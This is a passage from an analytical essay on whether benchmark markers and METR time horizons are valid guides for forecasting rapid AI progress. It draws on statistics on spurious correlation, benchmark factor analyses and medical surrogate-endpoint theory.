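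A wrong order would also cast doubt on human development as a guide. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that the method is feasible partly because abilities develop in sequence in living things. One of their examples is a musical protolanguage, which may have prepared our ancestors for grammar. They therefore want developmental psychologists and experts on animal minds to help order the milestones.

AI has gained abilities in a different order from humans. Children learn continually for years before they can understand a proof, whereas AI reached research mathematics while it was still poor at continual learning. The graph is consistent with this because it puts mathematics and continual learning on separate branches. Someone who assumed the human order would have taken weak continual learning as a sign that advanced mathematics was far away.

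This is probably because people and machines have different limits. A person becomes a mathematician by remembering years of lessons, so in people mathematics depends on lasting memory. A language model takes in the equivalent of those lessons during training and can then do mathematics with frozen weights. Human development can suggest which abilities support one another, but some of those dependencies come from the way people have to learn.

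### The authors' doubts and their reply

Cremer and Whittlestone raise many of these problems themselves. They consider the arrows uncertain, especially for a target as broad as human-level AI, and note that later research might add arrows and so create new canaries. They also admit that what a canary unlocks may follow too soon for anyone to prepare. A good map might also speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on.

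They recommend a low threshold for calling a milestone a canary, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing something important. This suits a government deciding what to monitor, since a false alarm mostly wastes some attention, but it suits a forecaster less well because frequent false alarms make a marker weak evidence.

Cremer and Whittlestone mainly reply that people already rely on such maps. Scientists act on one whenever they choose a project, and officials without a shared map must rely on individual scholars' ad hoc estimates, which Cremer and Whittlestone expect to be wrong more often than the joint view of a diverse group. This is a good argument for the full method, although a group can only average out mistakes that its members don't share. It gives little support to the trial, because a graph drawn by two people is not very different from the ad hoc estimates the method is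 meant to improve on.

### Putting dates on the map

An arrow doesn't show how long the next step will take, and Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that future maps include timescales. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, had already proposed a method for this, judgmental distillation mapping. Forecasters estimate when the nearer technologies will probably arrive, and experts judge how the later ones depend on them. A computer then repeatedly draws random dates from these estimates and calculates when the later technologies would follow.

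Suppose technology C needs both A and B, and arrives two years after the later of the two. A is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2032, and B in 2029 or 2031. The four combinations put C in 2031, 2033, 2034 and 2034, so the average is 2033. If A arrives in 2028, the two 2034 cases drop out and the average falls to 2032. If instead B arrives in 2029, C comes in either 2031 or 2034, and the average falls by only half a year. A is therefore the better marker in this example.

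Gruetzemacher considers the technique suitable for maps of 6 to 30 technologies, but it takes a lot of work and a diverse group of experts. The dates it produces also depend on whether the map shows the right dependencies. A map that showed advanced mathematics as requiring continual learning would have led forecasters to keep expecting a long delay right up to the proofs of 2026.

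## Whether different markers move together because of one cause

A map like Cremer and Whittlestone's treats each ability as a separate thing to watch. But AI's scores in mathematics, coding and science have mostly risen together, which suggests they may have a common cause. This could be weak evidence, though, because any two things that rise steadily will correlate.

### The trap in rising series

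Suppose two unrelated quantities each rise by one unit a year for 20 years, with independent random noise of variance 1 added to each yearly value. The steady rise gives each series a variance of (20² − 1)/12, or 33.25, and the noise brings the total to 34.25. The series share only the rise, so their correlation is about 33.25/34.25 = 0.97. But the correlation between their yearly changes is zero on average, because each change is one unit plus noise that is independent of the noise in the other series.

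The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and they correlated at 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a coincidence were many millions to one. But that test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the last, and in a slowly changing series each figure is usually close to the one before. The 46 years of data therefore contain far fewer than 46 independent observations.

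Yule imagined an enthusiast who would explain the correlation by a common factor, the progress of science, which drew people away from the church and also lowered the death rate. He thought this explanation was nonsense. The claim that a general ability drives all of AI's test scores has the same form, so it needs better evidence than the fact that the scores rose together.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the usual test for a relationship between series gives a false positive. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was about 75%. When they used five unrelated series to explain a sixth, it was 96%. When they tested the changes from one step to the next instead of the levels, it fell to between 2% and 10%.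 They advised economists to fit their models to both levels and changes. In their example, a regression explained 99% of the variation in the level of British consumption but none of the variation in its yearly changes.

This check works slightly differently for AI benchmarks, because each model usually gets one score on a benchmark instead of a new one every year. A researcher can fit a line predicting scores from release dates, then measure how far each model is above or below it. If models that beat the trend in mathematics also tend to beat it in coding, something besides release date links the two scores.

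Both checks can miss a real connection. If one steady cause had raised both series in the 20-year example by exactly one unit a year, their yearly changes would still be uncorrelated, because only the noise varies. A correlation that remains after the check is evidence of a link, but if it disappears, the data may simply be inconclusive.

### One factor from many benchmarks

Researchers usually look for a shared factor with principal component analysis. The method rescales the scores so that every benchmark has the same variance, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the total variance as possible, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variance. If every benchmark has a positive weight in the first component, a model that scores high on that component tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

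The size of the first component depends on how many benchmarks there are. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, it accounts for

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that correlate at 0.71 would give 77%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was typically 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's coding scores indicate its rank in mathematics nearly as well as other mathematics scores do. But Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks will correlate more strongly when the models tested span a wide range of release dates, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

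In the data behind Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance. The second is borderline significant, meaning it is barely larger than a component from random data would be. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

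Two 2026 analyses also removed the trend across release dates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The same model with a different reasoning setting counts as a separate configuration.

| Analysis | Share of the first component or factor | Share after removing the date trend |
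|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 50% | Not tested |
| Krakauer | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Zhu's shares refer only to the variance that the benchmarks have in common, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. But a large common factor remained in both analyses that removed the trend. Zhu's estimate of the drop in the factor's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so it's hard to say how much of the factor comes from the trend over time.

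Krakauer nevertheless argues that AI is becoming less general. When he analysed four benchmarks by period, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. Companies began to release models that reason at length before answering in that later period. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Random scores for four models on four tests would give the first component a share of roughly 60%. Zhu's later and much larger sample still had one dominant factor.

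Zhu provides better evidence that the general factor leaves something out. Economic benchmarks are tests based on paid professional or agentic work. Zhu withheld one at a time and predicted its scores from the other benchmarks. A single average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is real but small, and it appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. Tree-based methods did better with the single average.

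### Putting the factor on a scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same regularity to build a capability index. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models approach the top score, so an old model and a new one have often taken no test in common. But models released in between may have taken both sets of tests, and the index uses them to connect the two. It assumes that

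score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100% and gives 50% when C equals D. A computer finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

GPT-4 is rated 1.60 and GPT-5 is rated 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 26% for GPT-4. The regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a different scale on which GPT-5 is rated 150.

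The formula gives each model only one ability, so the existence of an index can't show that there is only one. The way to test this is to check how well the formula reproduces the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and Gemini models on a visual one.

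The index also predicts the logarithm of the time horizon, which is how long the tasks a model can complete take humans, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. This supports combining benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues compared levels rather than changes, and both the index and the time horizon rise with release date. Some of the close fit therefore probably comes from this shared trend, as did the correlation between church weddings and the death rate.

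### What the factor might be

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a common factor among the markers. Both would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but companies pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that can do everything.

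Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single general ability to explain this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could also arise if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. The correlations alone were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

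In the deep world, a rising index suggests that AI is also getting better at work nobody has tested it on, which may include inventing new ways to build AI, whereas in the contingent world it suggests progress mainly in what companies have chosen to pay for. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. That evidence is now dated, since newer Claude models are much stronger at mathematics, though either general improvement or heavy investment in the subject could explain this.

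Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have been trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what models saw in training. A company could run a more practical experiment by training a model heavily in one field and measuring how much it improves in others, compared with an otherwise identical model.

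Even in the deep world, the factor could only reflect abilities that the benchmarks require. If no benchmark required learning over several months, for example, a model that could not learn that way might still top the index. A factor that covered every ability relevant to research would still not show whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain the feedback loop.

### Computing power as the common cause

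The most likely common cause is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute usually do better across many tasks at once, and companies have increased compute rapidly.

The best evidence comes from families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, because comparing them is closer to an experiment than comparing models from different years. Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA to estimate how capability rises with compute. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units to the index, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

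Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores lasts. Using thousands of model versions, they estimated the highest score developers could typically reach with a given amount of compute, then checked this limit against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that stayed within the limit was less than two percentage points from the expected share. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same compute.

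Compute is therefore only one cause. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, of which better methods would have supplied about 0.3 with no increase in compute. The estimate for methods is rough, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does while answering, which matters a great deal for models that reason at length. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) excludes those models from its analysis of compute because its data do not cover computation done while answering.

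If training compute were the only common cause, markers should not correlate among models trained with the same amount of it. Zhu could run a similar test on only 58 models, because companies rarely publish their compute figures. Removing the effect of release date reduced the first factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, but removing date and compute together reduced it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this to newer models also being larger, which makes it impossible to separate the two effects in these data. Better training methods, which spread quickly between companies, could account for some of the remaining correlation.

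A shared cause makes ten rising benchmarks much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. If they correlate at 0.73, their average is about as informative as 1.3 independent benchmarks. Forecasting methods are also less independent than they look, because experts and traders read about the same benchmarks and the same spending on chips. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the recent shift toward earlier dates for human-level AI is more credible because expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute all show it. If growth in compute slowed, many of the markers would probably slow together.

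### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has a well-developed theory of when one measurement can stand in for another. A trial that measures deaths may take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this a surrogate endpoint, and they call the outcome they care about the true endpoint.

Prentice (1989) argued in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate endpoint must do more than correlate with the true endpoint. He required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect on that endpoint. If blood pressure is the surrogate, for example, two patients with the same history of readings should face the same risk, whichever drug they took.

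The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Investigators enrolled patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. They stopped testing encainide and flecainide in 1989. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

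Extra heartbeats were a real warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and 8.3% of the patients who took them died, compared with 3.5% of the others. A doctor who looked only at the heartbeat recordings would have thought the treatment was working.

Researchers often divide Prentice's approach into four conditions, as in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis. For AI, the "treatment" is a change in how developers build models, such as more compute or a new training method. The surrogate is the marker, and the true endpoint is the singularity.

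| Condition in medicine | Equivalent for AI | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | The change in development brings the singularity closer | No, but a company could measure its effect on the speed of AI research |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | The change raises the marker | Yes, by training models with and without it |
| The surrogate and the true endpoint correlate | The marker correlates with the singularity | No, but researchers can compare the marker with research speed |
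| The treatment has no further effect on the true endpoint once the surrogate is taken into account | Models with equal scores bring the singularity equally close, however developers built them | No, but a company could test the same thing for research speed |

To test the last condition, a company could take two models with the same index score, one that reached it through more compute and one through extra practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks. It would randomly assign the models to research teams and measure how fast each team progressed. If the teams using the first model progressed faster, the index would be missing something that matters for research. Even if the index passed this test, research speed would be only a surrogate for the singularity.

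Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a benchmark that was a good guide when developers improved models mainly by making them larger may not be one once they rely on a different kind of training.

Prentice's standard is so strict that he was pessimistic about finding measurements that met it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard's main requirement very high and probably unrealistic. A marker that fails the standard can still be useful if it captures most of a treatment's effect on the outcome. Medical researchers can estimate this share from past trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome, but forecasters of the singularity have no such trials.

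### Training to the test

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A benchmark score reflects both general ability and things that help only on that benchmark, such as having seen the questions. When nobody is trying to raise the score, differences between models mostly reflect general ability. But suppose a month of general research raises a score by two points and a month of practice on similar questions raises it by six. A company that needs a high score will choose the practice, and the score will rise three times as fast with little or no gain in general ability.

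This can happen without cheating. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model to check its progress. If they keep the changes that raise the scores, they will keep some that help only on the benchmarks. The score then resembles the heartbeat recordings in CAST, because the developers have found a way to raise it without improving what it was supposed to measure.

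Optimising for a marker distorts it less when a high score requires the ability itself. If a company trains a model to find faster ways of training models, and measures the result on full-sized training runs that it needs, it can raise the score only by making real progress. Practice on coding problems can also make a model better at coding in general. A fresh set of equally hard questions helps to show whether it has, since having seen the old ones no longer gives an advantage. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that stay secret or get new questions every month.

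Contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, can distort the measured pace of progress without changing which model looks best. Zhu reports a 2026 result for a price index built from benchmark scores. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 each year or more than 4 over three years. This could happen if contamination raised most new models' scores by similar amounts, which would change the measured pace but not the ranking.

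## Whether equal steps on a marker mean equal steps in ability

Even without contamination, a marker can rank AI systems correctly and still give the wrong pace of progress, because its scale may be uneven. Many forecasts now depend on the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers, but he also notes that the *AI 2027* team called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

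### From test results to a time horizon

METR collects tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. The AI system's own working time, which is usually much shorter, doesn't affect the length.

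Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. The constant β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends only on the ratio of t to h, so using it means assuming that every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

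Suppose an AI system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so making the tasks 16 times as long divides the odds by 16. The odds are therefore inversely proportional to task length, which means that β is 1. The system's 80% time horizon is one hour, and its 50% time horizon is four hours, where the odds are even.

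METR plots these horizons against the systems' release dates. In the 2025 paper, the best systems' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It gave almost exactly the same doubling time for the whole period (196 days), but 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

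### Where the scale runs out

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Alexander Barry of METR compared estimates with measured times where both existed, and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would make the best systems' estimated horizons too long.

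A horizon also becomes hard to measure once a system passes most of the tasks, a problem called saturation. Suppose a system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 50 hours, far beyond any task the system attempted. If the system had passed 55% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve would cross at 26 hours, and if it had passed 65%, the curve would cross at 150. A few lucky or unlucky results can therefore change the horizon severalfold.

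Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this situation in February 2026, when METR put its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

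The choice of curve also matters more in this situation. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow. For a strong system, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so correcting the mistake lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

Barry then tried other reasonable ways of estimating Opus 4.6's horizon. Alternative curves lowered it by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered it from 12 hours to about seven. When he changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's record had improved. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

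Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is saturated only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% success leaves plenty of room to measure further progress. The 80% horizons are indeed shorter. Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, has an 80% horizon of about four hours. But METR describes each system's whole curve with just two numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, and odd failures on easy tasks also distort it.

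Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, listed its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On one set of paid programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether AI could do it. Horizons also grow at different rates. METR's summary of its paper, *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, reports a doubling time of under three months on a benchmark of real software problems, less than half the seven months in the main result.

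### The measure in late 2026

The last system METR added to the version 1.1 chart, in May 2026, was an early version of Mythos Preview. Since then, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Some forecasters instead inferred horizons from capability indices. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes their rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This works only if the relation holds beyond the range METR could measure.

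METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks extend the scale, but their lengths are again estimates, so its upper part may still be less accurate than its lower part.

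### A statistical study of the chart

In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether METR's scale is even by reanalysing METR's public data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, assuming only that longer tasks are not easier on average.

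They compared two new models with a baseline, a variant of METR's method in which β is the same for every system. They chose this variant because it predicted results better than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures. Model 1 replaces the baseline's straight-line relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve and changes nothing else. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which human time only partly predicts, and allows for similarities between related tasks.

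Model 2 also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. If a system's attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting each model to four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. Both new models scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. But for most systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, and for the strongest ones all three models gave nearly the same curve.

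Their main finding is that tasks hardly get harder as the time a human needs for them goes from 2 to 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of that time. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The two steps look the same size on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases.

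Nguyen and Fithian also asked what would make a time horizon a valid measure of ability. They assumed that the tasks resemble real work, that one number can describe a system's ability and another a task's difficulty, and that human time has a clear meaning. Most critics dispute these assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian tested only whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether equal ratios of human time mean equal differences in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, which also makes the steps in difficulty unequal.

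Model 2 gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Model 2's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of ability, even though forcing a straight line through the flat region made its time horizons slightly wrong.

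Ability here is defined so that a one-unit difference between two systems changes the odds of success by the same factor on every task. In the earlier example, where β was 1, raising the horizon from four hours to eight doubles the odds on every task, so the odds on a one-hour task go from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and the success rate from 80% to 89%. For tasks of up to about a day, equal steps on METR's chart seem to be roughly equal steps in this kind of ability. But the result doesn't show that the steps take equal amounts of research, or that each brings the singularity equally closer. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the pattern should continue for longer tasks, where difficulty might again rise unusually slowly or fast.

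### From 1 hour to 2, and from 100 to 200

Whether the step from 100 to 200 hours is as big as the step from 1 to 2 depends on what makes long tasks hard.

Long tasks may be harder than short ones just because they offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. If a system makes such mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, each doubling of its 50% time horizon requires halving that rate. Going from one hour to two means cutting the rate from 0.69 to 0.35 per hour, and going from 100 hours to 200 means cutting it from 0.0069 to 0.0035. The two steps are equal in this sense, and if developers eliminate half the remaining mistakes every few months, the horizon doubles at a constant pace. The early record is consistent with this account, since METR found that an exponential curve fitted the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

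The case for acceleration is that long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Someone who can run a 100-hour project can probably run a 200-hour one, because both require planning, keeping notes and noticing when something has gone wrong. If an AI system learned to catch its own mistakes, they would stop accumulating, and a modest gain in ability could lengthen its horizon enormously. Kwa considers it a good argument that AI with fully general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

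The shorter doubling times since 2023 might be the start of this, but they have other explanations. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on version 1.1, estimates that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (learning from trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On this view, the acceleration comes from a temporary surge in one input.

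One argument for slowing is that METR's tasks are self-contained, and people and AI systems start them with little background knowledge, whereas most work that takes people months involves colleagues, changing goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. Kwa notes that it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system can work for three years with normal feedback from a manager or with no feedback. METR's suite had no tasks that could distinguish the two. Long projects are also harder to train on, because it takes longer to find out whether the system succeeded.

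Small differences in the assumed pace of doubling can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, requires seven doublings. If every doubling takes four months, that is 28 months. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, it is 38 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. According to Kwa, changing the assumption about how doubling times change in one well-known forecasting model moves the predicted date of the first AI system able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

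A constant pace per doubling describes the record reasonably well for tasks of up to about a day. METR has too few longer tasks with measured human times to distinguish the three cases, so a forecast that extends the line to tasks that take months or years depends mainly on which case the forecaster assumes.

### Sudden jumps from pass/fail scoring

Pass/fail scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a system must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Each improvement removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors, but to anyone who sees only the final result, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

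Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with large numbers, were missing from smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that most of the reported cases were measured with scores that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the same models improved smoothly with size.

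The jump can still matter in practice. For a bridge designer who needs every step of a calculation to be right, a system that is 90% reliable per step is useless, but one that is 99.9% reliable is very useful. It is a mistake, though, to infer from the jump that the underlying ability changed just as suddenly. Forecasters are most likely to make this mistake with milestones, because a milestone is a single pass/fail test.

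Time horizons reduce the problem by combining many tasks of different lengths. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate was therefore mostly an average of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. As systems improve, they become able to do different tasks at different times, so the average rises fairly smoothly.

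The jumps reappear when there are few long tasks. The public tasks raised Opus 4.6's horizon so much mainly because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that mostly involve optimising something. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had passed four of these tasks in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed each of those four at least 86% of the time. A small improvement can be enough to get a system over the pass mark on a task like this, so part of the apparent leap may have come from the scoring.

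### The defence of the long-run slope

METR's main defence is that the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa thinks the most important results are the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date, 2030, when a straight extrapolation reaches tasks of one working month. The longest tasks in the suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If one horizon at the end of that range is wrong by a factor of two, it is off by only one doubling in 13. Kwa therefore doesn't think it matters much whether the horizon of GPT-2, the oldest system on the chart, was half a second or three seconds.

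In November 2026, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks where people had failed or nobody had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, even though a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the doubling time.

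An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but this can't be tested with the public data. Most of the longer tasks also have no measured human times, and Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, is concerned that consistently wrong estimates of those times could have distorted the acceleration seen in 2025.

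The defence is convincing for the trend since 2019, but it doesn't cover the recent trend, which matters more for a singularity. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The number of doublings between the two systems went from four to almost six just because METR had revised its tasks. Both GPT-4 figures fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor indicator of difficulty, so the gap between them, though more than a doubling, may correspond to almost no difference in ability.

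### What would show that the scale is proportional

A steady slope shows only that the horizon has grown at a steady rate. To find out whether equal steps in the horizon are equal steps in ability, researchers need to compare them with something else.

Researchers could begin by testing today's systems on new tasks measured to take humans 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours. If each doubling in length cuts a system's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two, the scale is even in Nguyen and Fithian's sense. If the odds hardly fall after 64 hours, the longer tasks require little extra ability, and time horizons will soon grow very quickly without much change in ability. If the odds drop sharply at some length, the tasks beyond it require something today's systems lack.

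A company could also train a series of models by the same method but with different amounts of computation, and record how much more computation each doubling of the horizon took. Suppose going from one hour to two takes three times as much computation. If going from 100 hours to 200 also takes three times as much, the two steps are equal by a standard that doesn't depend on human working time. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, the later doubling reflects less progress, and a forecaster who counts the two equally will overestimate how fast AI is improving.

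Both tests need long tasks with reliable human completion times, which take a lot of work to measure. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Timing 30 tasks of 200 hours each this way would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, or about 12 years for one person working full time, even if every attempt succeeded.

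## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work and AI research

A perfectly even scale would still show only how well AI systems do on test tasks. A forecaster also needs to know whether systems with higher scores get more real work done. If a marker is valid in this sense, people should produce more with a higher-scoring system than with a lower-scoring one. Researchers can check this without waiting for a singularity. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record much of what they do.

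### Two trials with open-source developers

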